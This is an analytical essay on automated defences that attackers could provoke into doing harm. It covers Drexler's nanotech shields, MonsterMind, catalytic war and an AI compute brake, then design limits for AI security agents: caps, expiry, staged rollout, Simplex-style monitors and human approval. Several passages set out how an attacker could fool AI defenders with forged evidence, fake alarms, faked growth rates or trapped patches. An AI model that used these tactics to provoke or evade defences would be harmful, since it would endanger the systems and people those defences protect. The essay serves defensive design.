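In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler predicted that people would build assemblers, microscopic machines that can make almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. A maliciously or badly designed replicator (a machine that copies itself) might then spread like a germ. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle call the worst case "global ecophagy", in which tiny robots turn the natural environment into more robots. General-purpose assemblers remain hypothetical.

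Drexler wanted to build limits into early assemblers, such as counters that stop them after a fixed number of copies. But he expected somebody to make a dangerous replicator eventually, and he thought no fixed wall would hold against organised malice. He therefore proposed "active shields", automatic defences made of tiny machines that would fight dangerous replicators of all sorts, somewhat as white blood cells fight germs. They could also act before an attack, while somebody was building up weapons.

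A shield has to cope with anything an intelligent enemy might design, so Drexler wanted to test it against inventive opponents. Engineers, hackers, hobbyists and automatic design programs would build threats and shields and set them against each other in sealed laboratories, some with a work space no wider than a human hair. If anything broke through the wall, a charge would burn the contents. The wall could be very thick relative to the work space. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* compares a centimetre of wall around such a tiny device to kilometres of wall around a person. Promising shields would then be tested in Earthlike environments in space. Drexler reasoned that if automatic designers worked a million times faster than people, the shield's builders could do a million years' worth of engineering in one year.

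All this preparation would give the shield a set of planned responses, which Drexler hoped might cover every physically possible threat. But in his description the players try to beat the shield rather than provoke it. A laboratory the width of a hair also contains no forests or crops for a shield to damage, so a shield could win every battle there and still have a fault that appears only around living things. The trials in space would be more useful, especially if some players tried to make the shield attack its surroundings.

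Drexler also wanted to limit a shield's powers, and gave a defence against nuclear missiles as an example. Sensors in space would detect launches, and the system would try to destroy the missiles if they looked like a first strike. It would fire only at massive flights of missiles (his example was a thousand), so its owner could not use it to attack or to blockade space. It might be unable to tell the two sides apart. No general would give it day-to-day orders, and foreign inspectors could check its key designs, parts and production steps. Drexler compared it to a sea or a mountain range, which hinders any invader.

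These limits would protect quite well against provocation, because few harmless events look like a thousand missiles and a mistaken shot would mostly destroy missiles. An attacker could still try to use up the interceptors with decoys. Removing the system from the generals' control also means there may be nobody who can stop it when it is wrong.

A shield against replicators is much harder to limit in this way, because it has to work among bacteria, which are also tiny and copy themselves. Random mistakes would hardly matter, since a bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and a million billion of them weigh only about a kilogram. But a systematic mistake about one important kind of soil bacterium could do enormous damage. An attacker might provoke that mistake by releasing a replicator that shares its recognisable features with the bacterium, as in an allergy attack on a worm filter.

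### Joy's objection

Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reread Drexler's book after more than ten years and found some of its safeguards naive. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called the shield itself extremely dangerous because nothing could prevent it from developing "autoimmune problems" and attacking the biosphere. The novelist John Robert Marlow (2004) similarly described active shields as "seemingly suicidal".

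Joy does not explain how the shield would go wrong or why nobody could prevent it. He supports the claim elsewhere in the essay by arguing that people overestimate their ability to design things and that changes to complex systems have unpredictable effects. These are good reasons to expect accidents, but his claim that "nothing could prevent it" is much stronger.

His objection is stronger if attackers can provoke a shield. Suppose one does lasting damage in response to one alarm in 1,000. At one alarm a week, the chance of at least one such mistake within 20 years is 1 − 0.999^1,040, or about 65%. An attacker who can set off an alarm every day would reach the same probability in under three years without knowing what the fault is, and one who knows the fault may need only one alarm.

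Joy preferred "relinquishment", which means not developing the most dangerous technologies. He pointed to the United States, which had given up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Drexler had already argued against such a ban. He said that biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small, profitable steps, so there is no natural place to stop, and that inspectors can't count weapons too small to see. He feared that if democracies alone stopped, a more repressive state would take the lead.

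Joy agreed that checking compliance would be difficult but thought it possible. Much of the disagreement depends on this point. A shield adds an avoidable danger if a ban can work, but if a ban can't work, the biosphere has no defense against replicators without a shield.

### Do the replies cover provocation?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that nobody would want to live without an immune system just because it can cause autoimmune disease, since infections would soon kill them.

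Kurzweil's comparison is a reasonable answer to concerns about accidental malfunction, because it weighs a defence's benefits against its usual harms. But when a person's immune system kills them, the rest of the species survives, and evolution has been able to refine immune systems over countless such deaths. There is only one biosphere, so if a shield destroyed it, there would be no survivors and no chance to improve the design. The comparison also doesn't cover deliberate provocation, because an attacker would try to make the shield do as much harm as it could.

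Robert Freitas gave a different reason for hope in a paper on the limits of global ecophagy, published in the same month as Joy's essay. Replicators that consume living matter give off heat, and they give off more when they work faster. Freitas estimated that replicators slow enough to add only about 4°C to global warming would need about 20 months to finish consuming it. Careful monitoring should therefore detect them early.

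That argument concerns the threat rather than a shield's malfunctions, but it would help against both accidents and provocation. With months to spare, people could check an alarm before anything irreversible happened. Planetary-scale heat is also far harder to fake than a stray packet. But a small outbreak would produce so little heat that an ordinary fire could imitate it, and an attacker might be able to falsify the sensors' readings.

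Drexler proposed using redundancy to protect against malfunction. He imagined a bridge that needs five cables, each of which breaks about once a year and takes a day to replace. With six cables, the bridge should last about ten years, but with ten it should last over ten million, because it falls only if six break on the same day.

The calculation assumes that the cables break independently. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of a storm that breaks them all, the bridge will last at most about 27 years on average, even with a hundred cables. A provoker can have the same effect as the storm by showing every part of a shield the same false evidence.

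To make errors more independent, Drexler suggested giving the same task to several teams and letting their different designs vote. If three detectors each err independently in 1% of cases, a majority is wrong in only about 0.03% of cases. But different designs can share a weakness, like the AI models that were fooled by the same misleading bug reports. If an attack fools all three detectors, they will vote for the same harmful response.

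### MonsterMind

In August 2014, Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret NSA documents, told Wired magazine about MonsterMind, a programme to defend the United States against foreign cyberattacks. It would look for traffic patterns that indicated a known or suspected attack and block the attack from entering the country. According to the passage reproduced in *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014), similar programmes had existed for decades, but MonsterMind would add the ability to fire back, "with no human involvement".

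There is little public evidence about MonsterMind. SecurityWeek reported that Wired had reviewed some of the leaked documents, and The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* described MonsterMind as still "in the works". None of this coverage shows that the NSA finished it or what sort of counterattack it would have launched, and there are no reports of anyone provoking it.

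Snowden worried that attackers often route their traffic through computers in innocent countries and can forge its origin. The Dish's *This Snowden Profile Is Really About The NSA* (2014) quotes his example, in which somebody in China makes an attack look as if it comes from Russia and the United States shoots back at a Russian hospital. Reuters' *Cyber war program 'MonsterMind' could ignite accidental conflicts, warns Edward Snowden* (2014) also reports the danger to innocent third countries.

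Detecting the two tricks requires different evidence. Waiting for a completed connection would expose a forged return address, like those used in the attack on Tor, but not an attacker who has broken into the hospital's computer and attacks from there. In that case, the defender's telemetry correctly shows that the traffic comes from the hospital, but not who is controlling the machine.

Blocking an attack and firing back also need separate justifications. Suppose an attack would cause a loss of 100, a block would prevent 95 of it, and a needless block would cause a loss of 5. Under the earlier rule, the defender should block when the probability of a real attack exceeds 5/(5 + 95), or 5%. A counterattack can then prevent at most the remaining 5. If hitting an innocent hospital would cause a loss of 500, the defender should fire back only when the probability that it has the right target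 exceeds 500/(500 + 5), or about 99%.

Retaliation is easier to justify if it deters future attacks or stops a machine that is also attacking others, because it then prevents more loss. But it can deter attackers only if it hits the person responsible. An attacker who can direct the response at somebody else has little to fear, and may gain an extra reason to attack.

### Catalytic war

Strategists worried about a larger version of this trick long before MonsterMind. In a catalytic war, a third party provokes two powers into fighting each other. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction and remains unchanged. *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962) discussed the idea in a journal article. The main fear during the Cold War was that a small or new nuclear power would start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, but no catalytic nuclear war has happened.

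In *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Modern War Institute), James Johnson argues that digital technology makes catalytic nuclear war more plausible. He begins with a false 2016 report on the website AWD News that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry then exposed the story as fiction. The minister reacted to a forged threat before checking it, but the only response was his tweet, and Johnson does not show that the website was trying to start a war.

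Johnson also describes a "double-sided catalytic attack", in which a third party attacks both states and makes each blame the other. In another scenario, the attacker makes a fake video of one state's commanders planning a strike and leaks it into the other state's AI-assisted intelligence system. These scenarios are fictional, and Johnson accepts that they could end peacefully if somebody exposed the forgery or the governments spoke privately. Such attacks are most dangerous in a crisis, when leaders already expect the worst and have little time.

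Automatic retaliation would remove some of the time in which people could discover the trick. It could also turn a false threat into a real one. Suppose two countries have systems like MonsterMind, and each system answers an apparent strike with probability r. One forged attack then leads on average to

r + r² + r³ + … = r/(1 − r)

real strikes. If r is 50%, the average is one strike. If r is 90%, it is nine, and if both systems always fire back, the exchange never stops by itself. After the first real strike, better detection no longer helps much, because each side's evidence against the other is genuine.

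Johnson suggests stronger protection for nuclear systems, better launch procedures and more training to limit the consequences of errors. He also suggests using social media as an independent check on a government's claims about a threat. That seems risky, because a forger who can fool the intelligence system may well have planted the same story on social media.

### Should a shield act or only refuse?

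One way to limit a shield is to let it block or refuse things but never attack. It might drop hostile traffic, keep a door locked or decline to make a dangerous substance. A provoker could then make it refuse something useful, but could not make it attack a hospital in another country. People can usually lift a mistaken block, and neighbouring countries have less reason to fear a defence that can't strike them.

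Drexler's shields have to act as well as block, partly because some threats grow after they get past the barrier. If a gram of replicators doubles every hour, it becomes over a million tonnes in 40 hours, and a shield that guards only the border can do nothing about it. Similarly, an intruder already inside a network may need no further connection from outside. A shield that only blocks also lets attackers keep trying until something gets through.

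Refusal can also do great harm when it covers a whole society. A system that blocks every payment for a week stops people from buying food or medicine, even though it attacks nobody. Drexler's missile defence uses force, but only against missiles in flight. How far the harm can spread and whether anyone can reverse it therefore matter more than whether the system acts or refuses to act.

A review for the Arms Control Association quotes Johnson's view that handing decisions to machines is "a continuum" rather than a yes-or-no choice. For example, a shield could block attacks and prepare a counterattack on its own, but let people decide whether to launch it. An attacker trying to provoke a counterattack would then have to fool those people too, though in a crisis they may simply trust the machine.

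In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued for speeding up technologies that favour defence, preferably without giving a central authority more power. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he described an emergency brake for AI. Large AI computers would contain chips that let them run only if three international bodies all signed an approval each week, so any one body could stop the computers by refusing to sign. The approval would apply to every machine or none, which would prevent the bodies from switching off one company and sparing another. The goal would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI seemed about to cause a catastrophe.

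Buterin thought that merely having this brake would do developers little harm, and that limiting it to industrial hardware would avoid putting kill switches in people's laptops. Because the response is ready before any crisis and people decide when to use it, it avoids many of the problems of a synthesized response.

It could still be provoked, because all three bodies have to sign and a false alarm that convinces any one of them stops the machines. If an attacker has a 10% chance of fooling each body independently, the chance of fooling at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If it took two refusals to stop the machines, the chance would fall to about 3%, but one body that correctly saw a disaster coming could no longer stop them alone. By late 2026, defenders also rely on AI to find flaws and watch networks, so a pause could switch off many of their systems while an attacker with smaller,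 unregulated computers carried on.

### With nothing outside to restore from

After the CrowdStrike outage, people with working computers could repair the crashed ones. If a shield covering the whole biosphere caused harm, nobody outside it would be left to help. If a national shield caused harm, other countries could help, but the shield may have just attacked them.

Full-scale rehearsals are also scarce. A shield with a 26% chance of serious failure in each trial would still pass ten trials in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. Ten successes therefore can't confidently rule out a failure rate of one in four. Drexler's small battles could provide far more trials, but they would mostly test how well the shield fights replicators, not what it does to an ecosystem.

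When a response is irreversible, waiting for better evidence can be worth more than the earlier rule implies. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an attack is real, a response would prevent a loss of 100, and a needless response would do permanent harm of 80. Responding immediately gains 10 on average (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80). Now suppose the defender could learn whether the attack is real by waiting a day, but a response would then prevent a loss of only 80. Waiting gains 40 on average (0.5 × 80), because the defender never responds to a false alarm.

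Acting at once becomes the better choice if the threat grows fast enough. If only 5 of the original 100 could still be saved after a day, waiting would gain just 2.5 on average, less than acting at once would gain even with a 50% chance of being wrong. Replicators that double every hour would increase nearly 17-million-fold in that day. A provoker would therefore want to stage a threat that seems to grow too fast for anyone to check.

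## Design choices that limit the damage

An AI defender often has to act before it is clear whether an attack is real or its response is sound. Its designers can still set limits in advance on how much a response may affect, what evidence can trigger it and who may order it. Each limit makes some good responses slower or weaker, and an attacker who knows the limits can plan around many of them.

### Caps and expiry

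Suppose a response cuts off a share s of a system for t minutes. If every part of the system is equally valuable, the harm is at most

s × t

minutes of the whole system's service. Cloudflare's outage on 5 December 2025 hit about 28% of its traffic for 25 minutes, which equals 7 minutes of all its traffic. If the company had tried the change on 1% of its servers first and stopped there, the loss would have been 0.07 minutes, or about four seconds.

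This assumes that engineers would have noticed the fault just as quickly. With only 1% of servers affected, errors would have made up 0.28% of all traffic, so the alarms might have taken longer to go off. But even a two-hour fault would have lost only about 20 seconds' worth of traffic.

A cap limits s, and an automatic expiry limits t. An online shop could let its defender block at most 2% of customers with any one response and have each block expire after 30 minutes. One mistaken block would then lose the shop at most 0.6 minutes' worth of trade. Applying these limits takes no time during an attack, but they weaken the defence. Blocking 2% of customers does little against an attack from 20% of customer accounts.

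The limits also apply to each response separately, and an attacker can provoke many. Fifty such blocks could cut off every customer, much as Chung and Mok's many small worm filters did. The attacker can also trigger each block again when it ends. If a block lasts a day, one forged packet a day keeps an address blocked. If it lasts 30 minutes, the attacker needs 48 packets a day, which still takes almost no effort. Expiry therefore helps mainly with accidents and with attacks that somebody stops.

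A shared budget for all responses, such as five minutes of full service a day, would close both gaps. But an attacker could use it up before the real attack, just as they could use up a limit on the total traffic that worm filters may block. Reserving part of the budget for responses backed by stronger evidence, or letting a person extend it, would probably be better.

An expiry timer also has to keep working during the response it is supposed to end. A timer inside CrowdStrike's sensor might not have helped in 2024, because many machines crashed again each time they restarted. Some network routers use a more robust method, applying a new setting provisionally and restoring the old one unless an engineer confirms the change within, say, ten minutes. Engineers who accidentally cut off their own connection can't confirm the change, so the router undoes their mistake. But an attacker who can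 block the confirmation could use this feature to remove a good setting.

### Undoing a response

Defenders can only rely on reversing a response if somebody has tested the reversal. They can install the response on a spare machine, let the machine do some work, remove the response and check that everything still runs. This takes a few minutes for a firewall rule but may take hours for a patch. The machine needs to do some work before the removal because a patch may change how a shop stores orders, and the old program may be unable to read orders placed since then. Even a perfect reversal leaves some harm, such as leaked passwords or deleted files without backups.

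Attackers can also provoke a defender into withdrawing its own defenses. Mechanical Phish withdrew its patches when performance fell, although the patches weren't to blame. A defender can reduce this risk by leaving a few machines unchanged for comparison. If the changed and unchanged machines slow down together, the change is probably not the cause. An attacker who can tell the machines apart could overload only the changed ones, so the defender should pick the unchanged machines at random and keep the choice secret.

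### What no response may cut off

The formula for harm gives every part of a system equal value, but a shop's payment page matters far more than its share of traffic suggests. Designers can therefore list services that no automatic response may interrupt.

Making the list is slow, so people should do it before an attack. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, quotes Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos, who describes someone at a small water utility getting an alert at 2 a.m. That person may have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, a Russian opinion article on AI investigators, argues that a defender needs to know what each machine is for, who is responsible for it, what it is connected to and what happens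 if it stops. Without this information, an automatic defence might interrupt sales or cut a company off from its backups.

The list also has to cover whatever the essential services depend on. A water pump may need a control computer, which may need a login server, and staff need some way to reach all three. Cloudflare's customers ran into this problem in November 2025, when the outage disabled a test they had to pass before they could change their settings.

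An intruder who learns which machines are on the defender's do-not-disconnect list can hide on them. It is therefore safer to protect the service a machine provides than the machine itself. For example, the defender could cut a pump controller's connection to the internet but leave its connection to the pumps.

### Staged rollout and the attacker who waits

Suppose the shop installs a new patch on 1% of its servers, on 10% after an hour and on the rest after another hour. It handles a million requests an hour, so the patched servers receive 10,000 in the first hour. If the patch fails on one ordinary request in 1,000, the chance of no failures in that hour is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The shop would almost certainly catch the fault, but most servers would stay unpatched for up to two hours.

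Suppose an attacker has provoked the patch and knows a request that makes it fail. If the attacker sends that request during the first stage, 1% of servers go down and the shop withdraws the patch. After two hours, every server has the patch, so the same request takes them all down. If repairs take 25 minutes, waiting raises the loss from the equivalent of 0.25 minutes of full service to 25 minutes.

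Longer stages would not help, because no ordinary customer sends the attacker's request. The shop ends up with the same outage as if it had installed the patch everywhere at once, and its servers were exposed to the original attack for two extra hours.

Testing the patch during the first stage for inputs that make it fail might expose the trap. The shop could also protect a fifth of its servers differently, for instance by turning off the vulnerable feature instead of patching it. The attacker's request could then stop at most 80% of the servers, provided the two remedies don't share a fault. Customers on the unpatched servers would lose the feature, and staff would have to maintain two versions.

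### Evidence that is hard to fake

Better evidence can prevent a needless response. For example, a machine that receives one of Vigilante's self-certifying alerts tests it by replaying the attack. Many incidents can't be proven this way, so a defender has to combine weaker signs.

Suppose a real attack produces a certain sign ten times as often as normal activity does, and the defender initially sees a 1% chance of an attack. One such sign raises that chance to about 9%, and two independent signs raise it to about 50%. But if one attacker can fake both signs together, the second adds nothing and the estimate should stay at 9%. The number of separate sources an attacker would have to control is therefore a better measure of evidence than the number of alerts.

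For an online shop, the payment company's record of completed sales is a useful separate source of evidence. An outsider can easily create thousands of failed requests, but has to buy things to create sales. If errors rise sharply while sales stay normal, the payment service probably doesn't need a restart. This check would not expose an attacker who actually slows the shop down, because sales would also fall.

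Defenders also need to stop intruders from editing the records. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, recommends copying logs to a separate platform that staff monitor and protect from tampering. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance on the Australian government's cybersecurity website, suggests an isolated part of the network that may accept only log traffic. It also warns that automatic response software placed there may have trouble reaching the machines it needs to repair.

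Protected storage does not make the contents true, which is why AIOpsShield removes visitors' text before an AI reads the logs.

Missing records can be misleading too. A search that finds nothing may mean that nothing happened, that the AI searched badly, or that a machine stopped sending logs. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compares AIDA, an AI system for sorting security alerts, with five other approaches in a test that included 225 investigations of real attacks. At least one search found nothing in ten of these investigations with AIDA, compared with between 97 and 208 with each of the other approaches.

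AIDA can also challenge its own draft verdict. In 31 cases, the challenge corrected a draft that had wrongly treated a harmless alert as an attack. This is encouraging because a provoker relies on that kind of mistake. But if the records are forged, AIDA may well repeat the mistake when it rereads them, so the challenge should draw on other sources where it can.

The same independence matters when a defender tests its response. The filter in the worm example should block only delivery addresses over 200 characters, but it blocks all those over 100. If the defender builds its tests from the incident, it might try the attacker's 300-character address and a few short ones, and the filter would pass. Past orders would make a better test. If one order in 500 has an address between 100 and 200 characters, a random sample of 2,000 orders has about a 98% chance of including at least one such address.

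Running 2,000 stored orders through a filter should take seconds, although somebody has to collect the orders and keep them up to date. An attacker can still get around this test by exploiting a fault that no past order triggers or by targeting something new, such as next week's sale page.

### Playbooks first, new responses later

A synthesized response has had much less checking than a playbook, so it makes sense to give it less authority. An online shop might divide the steps like this:

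| Kind of step | Example | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Collect more logs | The AI, at any time |
| Small, temporary change | Make one customer log in again | The AI, with automatic expiry |
| Playbook | Isolate a staff laptop | The AI, if the evidence meets a preset standard |
| New, broad change | Patch every server | A person, after the tests finish |
| Irreversible change | Delete a database | A person, with a second person's agreement |

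Antipov argues for a similar division. He would let an AI investigate on its own within set limits, but would put tighter limits on its power to block systems, remove people's access or close a case.

Official advice mostly agrees. In its November 2026 alert, CISA tells organisations to name the people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" and to rehearse their playbooks. *As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace* (gHale, 2026) lists the six steps of Countershift, an FBI campaign launched on 30 November. One step is to defend "at machine speed" and decide in advance who can act in an emergency. Another is to require a person's approval for important decisions when using AI tools. These two steps conflict if a person has to approve each response during an attack, but not if people approve a playbook beforehand.

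NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is about a developer's own AI agents doing something unauthorised during training or testing, which is a different danger, but its advice on preparation is similar. It advises developers to write down the intended response to each defined scenario, build the means to carry it out automatically, and have people and AI systems try to defeat the controls before relying on them.

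The 2025 guidance on the Australian website is more cautious about automation. It warns that platforms that carry out playbooks automatically may mistake normal behaviour for an incident and isolate the people or machines involved. It says these platforms are usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team. The guidance attributes such mistakes to poor configuration and maintenance, but a well-configured platform can make the same mistake if an attacker imitates the incident it was built to handle. Neither the guidance nor CISA's alert discusses this possibility.

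Playbooks are also predictable. An attacker may be able to buy the same security product and test its standard playbooks to find the one that would hurt the shop most. The defender should run the same tests first. If the team knows that isolating the warehouse computer stops all deliveries, it can require stronger evidence before taking that step.

Even if new responses are confined to small, reversible steps, an attacker can provoke enough of them to cause an outage, or choose a moment when a temporary step does lasting harm. An hour without payments, for example, does far more damage on the busiest shopping day of the year than in February. The limits should therefore apply to the total effect of these steps and tighten at such times. An attacker might also keep the slower checks from finishing, as Zhou and colleagues did with filters on AI agents. If that happens, the temporary step should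 still expire on schedule, and the unfinished check should never count as a pass.

### A simple controller in reserve

Aircraft designers face a similar problem. A complex controller may fly better than a simple one, but nobody can prove it safe. Runtime assurance uses both controllers. In its best-known form, the Simplex design, the complex controller normally runs the system, while a monitor checks whether its next command could put the system into a state from which the simple controller couldn't recover. If so, the simple controller takes over.

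A state is recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. The monitor allows a command only if every state that could follow before the next check is recoverable. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over while it can still keep the system safe. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays safe. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the simple controller, but not the complex controller.

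Suppose the online shop has 100 servers and needs 60 to serve its customers. An AI defender can take servers offline. The simple controller can only stop it from doing so and restore servers from a clean copy. Up to five servers might fail between checks, so the monitor allows a command only if it would leave at least 65 running. The AI therefore can't take more than 35 offline, however badly it reasons. Counting servers takes almost no time, but verifying the simple controller may take months, and the limit could block a drastic response that the shop needs.

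An attacker could force an unnecessary switch from the AI to the simple controller, which is a weaker defender. If the attacker overloads 30 servers until they fail, 70 are left, and the AI can isolate only five more before it loses control. The simple controller then restores servers from the clean copy, but the copy still has the weakness that let the intruder in. The attacker can repeat the attack if the AI regains control after ten minutes, and needs to do it only once if a person has to give control back. A better monitor would block the excessive command and leave the AI in charge of everything else.

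The guarantee also covers only what the designers included in S. The AI could keep 65 servers running and still turn off the firewall. Nobody has equations for a computer network that are as reliable as the physics that limits how quickly an aircraft can lose height. The assumption that at most five servers fail between checks is therefore a guess, and an attacker can make more than five fail.

To avoid harming the system it protects, the autonomous defender in Kott's design may, in exceptional cases, contact a remote person, switch to a fail-safe mode or even destroy itself. An attacker might want to provoke the agent into destroying itself. Kott also wanted a clear procedure for handing control between the agent and a remote centre, so that they don't interfere with each other.

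### Do people catch bad advice?

Requiring a person's approval only helps if people reject bad responses. Antipov claims that analysts who were told "safe" by an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without it. The figure probably comes from an experiment in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025).

Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the AI agent in the experiment. He recruited 167 security analysts to judge whether emails were malicious. Each analyst received 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, while a control group had no AI help. A third group got the emails in the order the agent had chosen but didn't know about the agent. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in each set by labelling one attack safe and one harmless email malicious.

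| Email and AI verdict | Analysts with AI | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Attack labelled safe: analyst missed it | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless email labelled malicious: analyst agreed | 54% | 48% |
| Attack labelled malicious: analyst caught it | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless email labelled safe: analyst agreed | 86% | 65% |

The first row matches the claim in Antipov's article, although 46% is 2.7 times 17%, not quite three times. The claim applies only to attacks that the AI had wrongly called safe. The AI labeled most attacks correctly, and the analysts with AI did slightly better on those than the analysts without it. Overall, both groups caught about four attacks in five.

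The second row matters more for provocation, because the attacker wants people to approve a response to a false alarm. Bono concluded that analysts did not simply accept the agent's malicious verdicts, since the difference between 54% and 48% could easily be chance. But the groups had only 56 and 52 analysts, and each analyst judged only one planted false alarm, so the results are consistent with anything from about 13 percentage points fewer mistakes to 25 more. People were a weak safeguard either way, because about half of them misjudged these emails even without the agent.

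Analyst approval still helped somewhat. Of the agent's malicious verdicts, 80% were correct, compared with about 87% of those the analysts confirmed. But suppose a provoker sets off so many false alarms that only one in ten alarms is real. If analysts kept confirming 88% of the real ones and 54% of the false ones, only about 15% of the responses they approved would be justified. In practice, they would probably become more suspicious and might then start to reject real alarms.

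Bono's scoring may have made the analysts too willing to agree with the agent. They earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email. By the earlier rule for acting, answering "malicious" gave the higher expected score whenever the probability of an attack was above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. They also knew that the agent's malicious verdicts were correct 80% of the time. A person who has to approve a countermeasure that stops sales for an hour might be harder to convince.

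*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) offers smaller but more hopeful evidence. It describes an AI companion that drafts verdicts for analysts in a security team. On seven tickets, the AI called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the case as benign. Only one was a clear mistake by the AI, which misread a link to known malware, included in the alert as background, as evidence about the computer in question. In other cases, the analysts closed the ticket because the system had already dropped the suspicious traffic. They were in effect checking whether anything still needed doing, which is a useful check on a provoked response. The seven tickets do not show how many false alarms the analysts accepted.

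Approvers also depend on the information they are given. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, 18 Google analysts compared human-written and AI-written summaries of 50 real incidents. In 42% of the comparisons they found factual errors in the AI summary, and in 35% they found that it left out important details. Newer models may do better, but an approver who sees only a summary can't check whether the evidence came from someone outside the company. It would help to show approvers the original records, who could have written them, and what the response would do if the alarm were false.

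Human review also takes time. Bono's analysts needed about two minutes per email (the paper gives the times in seconds, but the figures add up only if they are minutes). One person can therefore judge 30 alarms an hour, and an attacker who sets off 300 creates ten hours of work. Many security teams are already behind. Antipov cites a survey of 1,450 security specialists by Vectra AI, which sells attack detection, in which organisations reported receiving nearly 3,000 alerts a day and leaving 63% of them unhandled.

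### How long should a defender wait?

The right delay depends on how fast an attack spreads. Otto (2026), in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*, reported that attackers using ARTEX, an AI tool for break-ins, had gained privileged access to an organisation less than three hours after targeting it. The FBI didn't say how common this was. Defenders have some time for testing if an attack takes three hours, but almost none against a worm like Slammer.

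Suppose a company's defender estimates a 50% chance that an intruder controls four machines. If the intruder is real, the number of compromised machines doubles every 30 minutes, and each additional one costs 1 unit to repair. An AI has written a response that would stop the spread across the whole network, but there is a 10% chance that it contains a serious fault, which would cost 200 units whether or not the attack is real. An hour of testing would reduce that chance to 2%.

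Waiting t minutes costs, on average,

0.5 × 4 × (2^(t/30) − 1).

During an hour of testing, the spread causes 6 units of damage. Testing reduces the expected damage of a fault from 20 units to 4, so it is worth the wait. If the same tests took more than about 95 minutes, the spread would cause more damage than the testing prevented.

The company could also use a playbook first. Suppose isolating the four machines costs 2 units an hour in lost work and slows any remaining spread, so the number of affected machines doubles only every two hours.

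| Plan | Spread during the delay | Isolation | Faulty response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the new response at once | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Test it for an hour, then use it | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Isolate the four machines, test for an hour, then use it | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6.8 |

A provoker would try to make waiting look too damaging. An attacker who already controls 32 machines could make four of them behave suspiciously, then eight, 16 and 32, so that the intrusion seemed to double every ten minutes. At that rate, waiting an hour from the first alarm would cost 126 units, and using the untested response at once would look like the obvious choice. But if the company isolated the first four machines and this slowed the spread by the same factor of four, the total cost of the third plan would rise only to about 10 units. The playbook therefore makes the decision depend much less on the apparent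 speed of the spread, which the attacker can fake.

The tests are less useful if the attacker has shaped the incident so that the response contains a hidden trap. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such a trap and ordinary tests can't find it. The response then does 100 units of damage on average, with or without the hour of testing. Keeping the four machines isolated for eight hours, while engineers search the response for bad inputs, would do about 46 units of damage, 16 from the isolation and about 30 from the spread.
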